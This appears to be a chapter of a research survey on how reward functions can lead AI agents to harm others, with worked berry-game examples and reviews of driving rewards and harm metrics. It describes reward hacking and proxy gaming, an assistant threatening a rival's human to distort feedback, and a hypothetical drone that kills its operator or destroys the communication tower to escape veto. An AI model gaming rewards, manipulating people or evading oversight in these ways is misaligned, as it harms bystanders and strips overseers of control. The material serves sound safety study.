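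Whether that is a good trade depends on whom the assistant should serve. A hospital might accept slightly slower help for a nurse if the robot stops blocking patients, but someone who bought a robot for their own home might not. The sum is also harder to compute in a crowd, because it requires knowing which actions every bystander can take.

### Threatening someone else's human

Many assistants learn their goals from people, so an agent can also cause harm by influencing what a rival's human tells the rival's assistant. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) explain this in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* with a hypothetical vaccine game, a worked example with no human players or trained agents.

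There are two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant. Two types of vaccine exist, and each human values them differently:

R = θ × (number of type 1) + (1 − θ) × (number of type 2)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The humans announce which type they prefer, and then the assistants make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. Suppose the first human prefers type 1 and the second prefers type 2. The first team's assistant benefits if the second team's assistant also makes type 1, so it threatens to destroy all the vaccines unless the second human hides their preference. The second human does best to give in. The second assistant then learns the wrong goal and works against the person it is supposed to help.

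Ward and colleagues propose giving each assistant a "shared value prior", an assumption that people want similar things. In this game, each assistant assumes that the two humans' values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 50 of each type is always worth 50, while making 90 of type 1 is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9. The limit is 1/18 because that is the difference between 5/9 and 1/2. If the humans honestly prefer different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other is below it. Since the two differ by less than 1/18, the first human's θ must be below 5/9, so making 50 of each is the better choice.

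The first assistant therefore now benefits from the second human's honest answer. If it forces a false answer, it may make 90 of one type when its own human would have been happier with 50 of each, so it does better to listen to the second human than to threaten them.

This works only if people have similar values. If the first human cares only about type 1 and the second only about type 2, an assistant with this prior will wrongly conclude that both are nearly indifferent between them. It will make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to its human, instead of 90 of the preferred type, which would be worth 90. Ward and colleagues also warn that an assistant seeking information might interrogate the other human, and that a threat can be informative because a person's response reveals something about what they want.

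In a comment on an informal summary by Ward (2022), Rohin Shah objects that the protection is probably temporary. Once an assistant has learned all it can about its own human's wishes, it can learn nothing more from the other human's answers, and it again has a reason to manipulate. Ward accepts the point and is unsure whether to endorse the prior at all. One possible improvement is to keep the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling people's preferences as changing over time.

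## How can a reward function be checked before agents are trained on it?

In most of the cases so far, researchers learned that a reward encouraged harm by running agents and watching what they did. A designer can catch some of these faults before training by working out by hand how the reward function would score a harmful course of play. Researchers who did this for self-driving cars found serious flaws in published reward functions. The method covers only the harms that someone thinks to test.

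### The price of a shove

In a break-even test, the designer adds up the reward for one course of play with the harm and one without it, then finds the point at which the totals are equal. That point shows the trade-off between reward and harm that the designer has set, intentionally or not.

A shove in the berry game raises the agent's total from 100 berries to 160, so the penalty must exceed 60 to make shoving the worse choice. A penalty of 61 leaves the agent with 99 berries after a shove. That penalty equates to about 3 berries for each of the 20 rounds the partner is excluded, although the partner loses 5 a round. The agent will still shove whenever it stands to gain more than 61 berries, so a fixed penalty can fail if the gain from shoving rises.

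The same calculation works when harm is only a risk. Suppose that before the first round the agent can lean across its partner for one extra berry, and that leaning sometimes knocks the partner out for the usual 20 rounds. With a penalty of 61, a knock leaves the agent only 1 berry worse off, because it gains 60 from the partner's absence. The agent breaks even if every lean knocks the partner out, and comes out ahead on average at any lower risk. With a penalty of 160, a knock leaves it 100 berries worse off, so it breaks even at one knock per 100 leans. The designer can then judge whether a one-in-a-hundred risk is acceptable, which is easier than judging whether 160 is the right penalty.

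### Kilometres per crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest application. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined the rewards in 10 of them closely, often asking the researchers for missing details. All ten rewards were for simulated driving, mostly among other road users. Only one came from an entertainment game, about racing, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world safety standards.

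The first check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. For example, the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre travelled. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway collects about 501 points, while a parked car gets 0. Collision damage takes off at most 0.00002 points, and leaving the lane takes off another 2.

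The other two rewards passed this comparison, so Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk each one tolerates. They looked for the chance of success, *p*, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

score for parking = p × (score for a safe trip) + (1 − p) × (score for a crash)

One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a crash, and adds 1 point for getting across. A safe four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second limit scores −1. The equation gives p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings for every crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, trying to cross scores the same on average as sitting still when there is one crash every 0.11 km.

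The most cautious of the nine reward functions, for a car driving through crowds, breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, who travel about 2,000 times as far between crashes. Sober drivers of the same age travel 37 times as far between crashes as the drunk ones.

The exact distances depend on assumptions about route lengths and time limits. If the intersection task used the 60-second limit from its harder version, and a safe crossing still took four seconds, sitting still would score −3 and the reward would break even at a crash every 0.05 km. The appendix also misprints the crowd-driving reward's score for a crash as −515.71. The reward's formula gives about −2,342, and the 1.02 km figure is based on that score. Neither issue comes close to closing a 2,000-fold gap.

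If a car earns 1 point per metre, a crash penalty must be about 2 million points to cancel the reward from 2,000 km of driving. A car facing such a large penalty might learn never to move, because it crashes constantly early in training. Knox and colleagues say designers can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

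These comparisons are two of eight checks. In the journal version, Knox and colleagues (2023) add a count for missing considerations, which they admit is highly subjective.

| Question for the designer | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of a good outcome? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above parking |
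| How much risk does it tolerate? | All 9 tolerated more than a drunk teenager's |
| Have agents learned a loophole? | One case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | Yes in all 10 |
| Does it count anything twice? | No tally |
| Did the designers adjust it by watching agents learn? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
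| Does the publication describe the whole task? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

The question about missing considerations is the most relevant to harm to others. Knox and colleagues' list of what a driving reward should cover includes effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers on self-driving cars pay too little attention to designing the reward.

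Adjusting a reward while watching agents learn probably removes the most obvious loopholes. But Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched. If so, they have tested the reward only on agents weaker than the one they will use.

### Why a weak agent is a poor test

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four simulations, and their results show how much an agent's strength can matter. They sort the faults into three kinds, each of which could also occur in the berry game.

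| Fault | In traffic | In the berry game | Lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Taking off only 20 berries for a shove | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of journey time | Rewarding the partner's presence, so the agent lets it stay but takes 8 of every 10 berries | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Measuring speed only near the merge | Counting the partner's berries only in rounds 1 to 10, so the agent shoves in round 11 | 1 of 1 |

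The highway merge from the first section is the traffic case with the wrong concept. Larger networks raised the average speed by stopping their car on the ramp. Each network sets its car's acceleration using the position and speed of that car and of the cars just ahead and behind. The "human" drivers around it are programs that go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front.

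An example with invented numbers shows how the break-even test exposes the fault. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. If a tenth merges and slows everyone to 17, the average speed is 17. If the tenth car stops on the ramp instead, the other nine keep going at 20 and the average is 18, although one car never arrives. The two averages are equal when merging slows the traffic by 2 metres per second, so the reward favours stopping whenever merging would slow it by more. A designer who trained a small network instead of doing this calculation would have seen the car merge and missed the fault, because only the larger networks learned to stop.

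Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell sharply at a certain size, and the agent began to behave differently. In the epidemic simulation, for instance, the reward ignored political cost, and a larger network tightened distancing rules much sooner than a smaller one, when the public could see few signs of infection. A designer could not have predicted such a sudden change from a steady trend among small networks.

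Longer training, like a larger network, can make an agent strong enough to expose a flawed reward. In the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement looked harmless when Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward eventually fell.

Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise and fall together can miss an exploitable proxy. The two did so in most of these simulations, even where agents were exploiting the proxy. A proxy can track the true reward well in ordinary play but stop matching it in an unusual line of play that a strong agent finds.

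With language-model agents, a designer may never see a weak stage. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small text worlds in which the agent receives one score while the researchers keep a second, hidden score for safety. Without any training on the task, leading models earned high visible scores but failed on the hidden ones.

Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad policies after training but before anyone relied on them. Their detectors compare a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy in the same situations, and flag large differences. One detector scored 89 percent on a traffic bottleneck but 45 percent on the epidemic, where 50 percent is no better than chance. Another scored 88 percent on the epidemic but 57 percent on the fault of scope. Each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, so a designer facing a new game would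 not know which one to trust. The researchers had also made the job easier by leaving out policies that were hard to classify.

### When a reward treats a means as an end

A designer can have a program learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. Typically, people watch two short clips of play and choose the one they prefer. They often choose a clip because of what it is likely to lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that the learned reward can then give points for a step toward a goal as if it were a goal itself, and that even a small such mistake can ruin the result.

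One example has three situations: an ordinary one worth 0 points a step, a means to the goal worth −1, and the goal itself, worth some large number M. At each step, an agent trying to leave the ordinary situation has a small probability ε of reaching the means. From there, it can go on to the goal and then return to the ordinary situation, or it can stay at the means indefinitely.

If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full circuit lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the ordinary situation, and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 1.12 a step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the means *w* points instead of −1, a circuit earns 20 + *w* points over 17 steps under that reward, while staying at the means earns *w* points every step. The two averages are equal when *w* is 1.25. Above that, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying at the means forever. The person who wanted the goal then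 gets −1 point a step, the worst possible average.

When the goal is harder to reach again, a smaller mistake is enough to cause this. In a game where the goal is worth 20, the break-even value of w drops to about 0.2 if ε is 1/100.

Mistakes in practice could be much larger. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge each by everything it leads to, a standard method will learn each step's long-run worth instead of its reward. In the example with ε = 1/15, the method would rate the means 16.8 points and the goal 18.9 points above the ordinary situation, so an agent trained on the result would stay at the means. If people compare longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and long-run worth.

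The proof about small mistakes covers only this three-situation game. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever a goal is hard to revisit but the means of reaching it is easy to repeat. They cite an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

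The mistake that left an agent harmlessly stuck on a ladder could encourage harm in a game with a partner. Suppose people watching the berry game prefer clips in which the agent helps a fallen partner up, because a partner on its feet can eat. A reward learned from those choices might give the agent points for each rescue. An agent that can also shove would then have a reason to keep knocking its partner down. The break-even test would expose this, but only if the designer thought to add up the points for a shove followed by a rescue.

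### Language models as authors and auditors

Language models can now write reward functions as code. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested Gemini 3 on epidemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. When they simply asked the model for a reward function, giving it an extremely detailed description of the true reward often led to no better result than giving it no description.

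Their own method worked better. One copy of the model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and they choose a few things to measure, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown. A program then generates pairs of outcomes, a judge chooses the better of each pair, and the program finds weights that fit the choices. The method resembles a long series of break-even tests, and it can assess how bad an outcome is without letting an agent cause it. But in the experiments the judge was either a known reward function or Gemini 3 itself, so the results don't show how well people would make these choices.

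Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared a learned reward with the true one by using each to rank the same 500 runs. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. It may miss the faults that matter most, because the 500 runs came from agents training on the true reward. Those agents had little reason to learn the tricks that a faulty reward would encourage. In the berry game, a reward that ignores shoving could get a high coefficient on 500 games in which nobody shoves.

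A language model's judgement also needs checking. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) audited 9,954 scores that a language model had given to moves in Connect Four. They worked through the possible replies to each move and found 3,444 avoidable blunders, 556 of which (16 percent) the model had scored as good moves. They also found errors in their own earlier answer key. Connect Four has no partner to protect, but its rules are simple and both players see the whole board, so a blunder there is usually easier to recognise than harm to a partner.

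*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes a routine for flagging faulty rewards while a language model revises them. But the routine relies on results from training runs, so it could still miss a fault that appears only in stronger agents.

### Harms that nobody lists

A designer can penalize a harm only after identifying it. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) offer one explanation for why designers leave harms out. People choose a reward by imagining how the agent will respond to it, and they may not mention outcomes they wrongly believe are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. A designer who did not know that the berry game allowed shoving would not write down any course of play that included a shove, and would see nothing wrong with rewarding the agent for its own berries.

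Asking the designer to approve the reward doesn't solve this, because the designer judges it by the same mistaken understanding of the game. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a supervisor who has confused two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. This supervisor would reject any reward that makes the agent press the safe switch and accept only rewards that lead it to the unsafe outcome.

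One proposed check is a program that works backwards from the reward to what its designer probably expected, then asks questions to settle the doubtful cases. It could raise an outcome that the designer had dismissed as impossible. But it can ask only about differences that the agent's model of the world contains. If the berry game records where the players stand and how many berries they hold, but not whether a fall injures them, the program cannot ask about injuries.

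## How is harm to other players measured once agents are playing?

Researchers can count the bad acts an agent commits, compare its partner's score with some standard, or work out what would have happened to the partner if the agent had acted differently. Which of two agents is rated more harmful can depend on the method.

### Counting bad acts

The simplest measure is a count of events, such as beam hits in Gathering or taps of the power grid in DECIDE-SIM. Counting is easy, but somebody has to list the harmful acts beforehand. If the berry designer counts only shoves, an agent that pushes ahead each round and leaves its partner only 2 berries would be recorded as doing no harm.

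Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tried to label every morally significant event in 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking each line where such an event happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whom it affects and how serious it is, on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder counts 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act gets the same label even if the circumstances might justify it.

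Other researchers later checked the labels in context by asking five crowdworkers to judge each of a set of game snippets (*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, 2022). The workers saw a moral issue in 81 percent of the situations that the source-code labels marked. The finer details of the labels were less reliable.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested an agent called CALM, in which a language model suggests commands and a network trained on the game's score chooses among them. They added an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained on everyday moral judgements. If this second model rated a command immoral, the program lowered the command's estimated value so much that the agent almost never chose it. The table shows the total seriousness of each player's bad acts towards others.

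| Player | Harm per episode | Share of available points won | Harm per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CALM with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced harm by 39 percent with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives 64 percent, which does not match its table. Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for about half of the reduction. Nearly all the harm disappeared when the true labels replaced the second language model, so most of the harm that remained with the model came from acts it had failed to recognise.

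Human experts have the highest count of immoral actions because they finish the games, which reward some of those actions. Of the actions that earned points in the expert walkthroughs, 17.2 percent were labeled immoral. Per point of progress, the experts did much less harm than CALM, and the random player did the most. A raw count can therefore make an agent look harmless when it just gets stuck early.

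### MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of text games, followed in 2023. It has 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes, and players choose from listed options instead of typing commands. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power-seeking, and losses of well-being for other characters.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) report results from ten of the games, using labels that combine several experts' judgements. They scale violations so that a random player scores 100.

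| Agent | Game points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained for reward with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for reward, then half steered by classifiers | 15.6 | 100 |
| Fully steered by classifiers | 11.9 | 95 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2 7B) | 12.8 | 104 |
| The same language model with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 |

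The agent trained for reward committed 62 percent more violations than the random player. But it also scored far more, and committed about a third fewer violations per point. As in Jiminy Cricket, which of the two does worse depends on whether the measure accounts for progress. Adding a conscience during training removed most of the excess violations and lowered the agent's score by only about 7 percent.

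Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer a finished agent without retraining it. Their classifiers estimate how likely each option is to involve a given kind of violation, and the program combines these estimates with the agent's own preferences. When the two were weighted equally, the agent lost almost half its points. Steering reduced the targeted violation more than it reduced violations overall. Agents fully steered away from killing did so about half as often as the random player, but total violations fell only slightly on average across all the steered agents. An agent that avoids one kind of violation may still commit the others.

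We can learn little about current agents from these scores, because LLaMA 2 7B is a small model from 2023 that earned barely more points than random play. The original 2023 experiments used the stronger GPT-4. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), an ethical instruction improved the language-model agents' behaviour in every category except deception, which got slightly worse. The best-behaved agent was also told not to care about collecting achievements.

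### When a language model does the counting

Researchers often ask a language model to read the logs and mark the bad acts, because labelling by hand takes months and an open-ended simulation has no fixed scenes to label in advance. In *Survival Games*, Chen and colleagues told the model to count direct acts, attempts and accidents, but not hypotheticals or acts by other characters. It still marked an agent as spying when the agent was only looking for a chance to get food.

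The results depend considerably on what the judge labels as spying. Without those violations, DeepSeek-R1's total over three runs falls from 13 to 2, compared with 1 for DeepSeek-V3. The judge also gives a separate yes or no for each kind of wrongdoing, so one planned theft could count as stealing, deception and intended harm. Chen and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

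A fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90 percent of thefts and 90 percent of harmless acts, roughly the accuracy that Mujtaba and colleagues report for their classifiers. If an agent commits 50 thefts in 1,000 acts, the judge flags 45 of the thefts and 95 harmless acts, so about two-thirds of its 140 flags are wrong. An agent that never steals would still get 100 flags in 1,000 acts, so the flag counts understate the difference between the two agents.

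Researchers can correct the total if people label a sample of the same log and measure the judge's errors:

true count = (flags − false-alarm rate × number of acts) ÷ (share of real thefts flagged − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (140 − 100) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 50. The correction is reliable only if researchers know the error rates for each agent they compare. A robot that writes in its log that it hopes to find food may be flagged more often than one that behaves identically but writes less. A judge may also treat models from its own family differently, as may have happened in Emergence AI's Gemini town.

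### The partner's score

A measure based on outcomes compares how the partner fared with a baseline, which is how it would have fared under a different course of events, so the measure needs no list of bad acts. In the berry game, the partner would have had 100 berries after 20 rounds if the agent had picked peacefully. If the agent had been absent, the partner could have picked its limit of 8 every round and finished with 160.

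| What the agent does | Partner's berries | Loss compared with a peaceful agent | Loss compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks peacefully | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Pushes ahead and takes 8 a round | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Shoves | 0 | 100 | 160 |

By the second standard, even peaceful picking deprives the partner of 60 berries. That may be the right standard if the bushes belong to the partner and the agent is a robot someone brought into the garden. If the players have an equal claim to the berries, peaceful picking is a better baseline.

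The answer also depends on the rules of the game. In the version where the bushes need two players to water them, the crop falls to 4 berries a round when one player is gone. A partner left alone would then finish with 80 berries, so a peaceful agent leaves its partner 20 berries better off.

The MACHIAVELLI scores also use a random player as their baseline, which is convenient because anyone can run one. A score of 100 means as much harm as random play, which may be a lot because a random player commits many violations.

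### Agents among strangers

How a partner fares also depends on who the partner is. Agents that train together adapt to one another, and may treat a stranger worse or let a stranger exploit them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for how agents behave with unfamiliar players. Melting Pot has 21 games for 2 to 16 players, and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in each game as much as their designers like, but not with the players they will meet in the test. The newer *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this approach.

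The unfamiliar players are programs that the researchers trained beforehand to behave in particular ways. In Cleanup, for example, one kind cleans the river only if others are cleaning. Some scenarios place a few of the tested agents among a majority of unfamiliar players, and others place a few unfamiliar players among the tested agents. In other scenarios, every player is a copy of the same agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does.

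In the berry game, an agent that always shoves would get 160 berries with a peaceful stranger. Two copies of it would average 80 each if a coin toss decided whose shove succeeded, less than the 100 each that two peaceful agents get. Testing the agent with a copy of itself would therefore reveal a fault that can't be seen in its score with strangers.

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that trained on the group's average reward. The prosocial agents generally scored lower in the tests than the selfish ones. Many had trained only with other cooperators and had never learned to deal with players who took advantage of them. Sharing rewards can also produce lazy agents, because an agent is rewarded for work that others do. But in the game Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play.

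Melting Pot's main score counts only what the tested agents earn, so a selfish agent can raise it by exploiting strangers. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring what the strangers earn. They did this in games that were not purely competitive, excluding scenarios where the tested agents were in the majority. On average, the strangers earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were cooking and chemistry games, in which the prosocial agents had not learned to do their share of the work.

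A prosocial agent can thus be a better partner and still get a lower test score. The published figures for the strangers' earnings place each agent on a scale set by the results in that scenario, so they show which agents the strangers earned more with, but not whether the strangers would have earned more without them.

### What would have happened otherwise

An average can hide harm even when the baseline is clear, because gains for some people offset losses for others. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80 percent survival rate, but it cures those 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

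| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. It may choose treatment 2, which kills 10 patients who would have recovered by themselves, even though treatment 1 saves as many people overall and kills nobody. In a game, an agent that rescues 40 partners and ruins 10 could produce the same average outcome for its partners as one that rescues 30 and ruins none.

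Richens and colleagues start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They make the comparison with a chosen default action:

harm = sum over y* of P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. P is the probability of y* given everything that happened. The "max" counts a case as zero if the person would have been no better off under the default, so one patient's rescue cannot cancel another's death. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The berry game has no randomness, so if the default is peaceful picking, the harm from a shove is 100 − 0 = 100 berries.

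Avoiding risk differs from avoiding harm. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment for Alice, who expects a return of 100 dollars, give or take about 100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return 80 dollars, or make a trade that adds 10 dollars whatever happens. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which also multiplies any loss. One that penalises variation in the return never makes the 10-dollar trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. One that penalises harm heavily enough, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the 10-dollar trade.

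Richens and colleagues also prove a general result about objectives that, like ordinary rewards, depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. It applies when the person cares about outcomes and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person on average. The theorem does not establish how common such changes are.

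Avoiding harm may require giving up little benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues found a dose that cut expected harm by 90 percent while reducing the average benefit by 2 percent.

Harm is difficult to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In a simulated game, a researcher can often replay the game from a saved position with the same random numbers and the default action. Nobody can do this with a human partner, who remembers the first match. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help an expert make predictions, and defines harm as making the expert wrong in cases the expert would have got right alone. Under certain assumptions, researchers can use past data to estimate the average harm, or at least put limits on it.

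With language-model agents, researchers may also need to know what the agent would have chosen in a different situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) tests a method on scenes from MACHIAVELLI. The method compares choices by their labels, such as physical harm or dishonesty, because word-by-word comparison fails when the number of options changes.

### A rival definition

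Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever is asking about the harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead use a default level of well-being. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below that person's default level and worse than the outcome some alternative would have caused. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects them.

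The two definitions can give different results for the berry game. Suppose the partner's default level is 80 berries, and the agent takes 6 berries a round and leaves 4. The partner finishes with 80, so the agent has done no harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition. The harm is 20 berries under Richens and colleagues' formula, with peaceful picking as the default.

The definitions also differ in how they treat causes. In one case, a third player would have shoved the partner a moment later if the agent had not. The partner would have had no berries either way, so there is no harm if we simply compare its berries with and without the agent's shove. Beckers and colleagues use a theory of causation that can hold some facts fixed while the agent's action changes. If we hold fixed that the third player did not shove, the partner would have had 100 berries without the agent's shove, so the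 agent did harm it. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by counting only the agent's direct effect on the partner and ignoring its effect on the third player.

Beckers and colleagues object that letting the researcher choose what to hold fixed makes it too easy to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him.

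Another dispute concerns a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues argue that prescribing the drug is the obvious default, so the formula would wrongly show no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, and that the natural one here is giving no drug. With that default, the formula does show harm.

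The choice of alternatives matters as much as the choice of default. In Richens and colleagues' example model, 20 patients in 100 die under each treatment, and 16 of those 20 would have survived with the other treatment or with none. If survival is the default and each death is compared with the best of these alternatives, the two treatments look equally harmful. This comparison instead measures how often the doctor missed a chance to save someone.

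Beckers and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about which alternatives were available. They imagine a self-driving car that slightly injures its driver, Bob, by swerving into a fence to avoid a stationary car. The manufacturer says the only other option was a worse crash. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. Applying their definition shows that the dispute is about whether alerting Bob was a real option, but it doesn't settle who is right.

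For simulated games, comparing against a named default action is usually more practical, because one replay from the same position can give an answer. The rival definition may require searching many combinations of alternatives and fixed facts, and Beckers and colleagues expect people to use it on small causal models. A designer unsure of the right default can replay the berry game once with a peaceful agent and once with no agent, and report the partner's loss relative to each.

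## What happens when the designer adds a penalty for harm?

A penalty stops a harmful act if it exceeds what the agent gains from the act and the agent has no other way to get that gain. In the berry game, a shove gains the agent 60 berries, so a penalty of 61 is enough, but small changes to the game make that penalty fail. Researchers have tried more general methods: penalizing any large change to the world, rewarding the agent for what other players can still achieve, and setting a limit on harm while the training algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty to meet it. These methods help with some of the difficulties, but a designer still has to decide what counts as harm.

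### Sixty-one berries

The table starts with the original game and a penalty of 61 berries for each shove, then keeps the penalty and changes the game.

| Version of the game | Agent's berries with peace | Agent's berries with harm, after any penalty | Partner's loss from the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shove excludes the partner for 20 rounds | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| A shove excludes the partner for 40 rounds | 200 | 259 | 200 |
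| The agent can block the partner's path for 20 rounds | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| The agent can block, but then picks only 6 berries a round | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The agent gains 3 extra berries for each round of an exclusion, so a 40-round exclusion gains it 120 berries, about twice the penalty. The gain exceeds the penalty once an exclusion lasts 21 rounds. A penalty of 1,000 would outweigh the gain from exclusions of up to 333 rounds, and a penalty that rose with the damage would increase automatically as exclusions got longer.

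A larger penalty for shoving does not discourage blocking. If the agent can keep its partner from the bushes by standing in the partner's path, and the designer penalizes only shoves, the agent blocks and collects 160 berries. The partner still gets nothing, but a designer who counts shoves would see the number fall to zero and might think the problem was solved.

The penalty in the last row is worse than no penalty. The agent switches from shoving to blocking, which it previously had no reason to do, and the pair's total falls from 160 berries to 120.

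The designer can add blocking to the list of penalized actions, but the agent can still push ahead each round and take 8 of the 10 berries. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe listing such safety rules explicitly as laborious and brittle. Removing the shove from the game has the same weakness as penalizing it, because the agent can still block.

### The drone story

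At a London conference in May 2023, US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton described a simulation that never took place, in which a drone attacked its own operator. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, reports that Hamilton later said he "misspoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military.

In the story, a drone earns points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator makes the final decision on each one. The drone loses those points whenever the operator refuses, so it kills the operator. The trainers then deduct points for killing the operator, and the drone destroys the communication tower instead. As with blocking in the berry game, the penalty applies to one way of getting more reward but not to another.

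Attacking the operator or the tower is optimal only if the drone may fire unless someone tells it not to. Suppose there are ten sites worth 1 point each and the operator refuses four. An obedient drone scores 6. If silence counts as permission, a drone that cuts off the operator scores 10. If the drone needs a "yes" for each site, it scores 0 after cutting off the operator. A 5-point penalty for attacking the operator would reduce the score for doing so from 10 to 5, but the drone could still score 10 by attacking the tower. Requiring a "yes" would remove the reason to attack either, as long as the drone couldn't fake one.

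In Hamilton's account, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the operator approves targets, which makes the attack harder to explain. Another question raised in the article is why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. For the story to be true, the simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as possible targets, and the drone would have to attack them often enough in training to discover the benefit.

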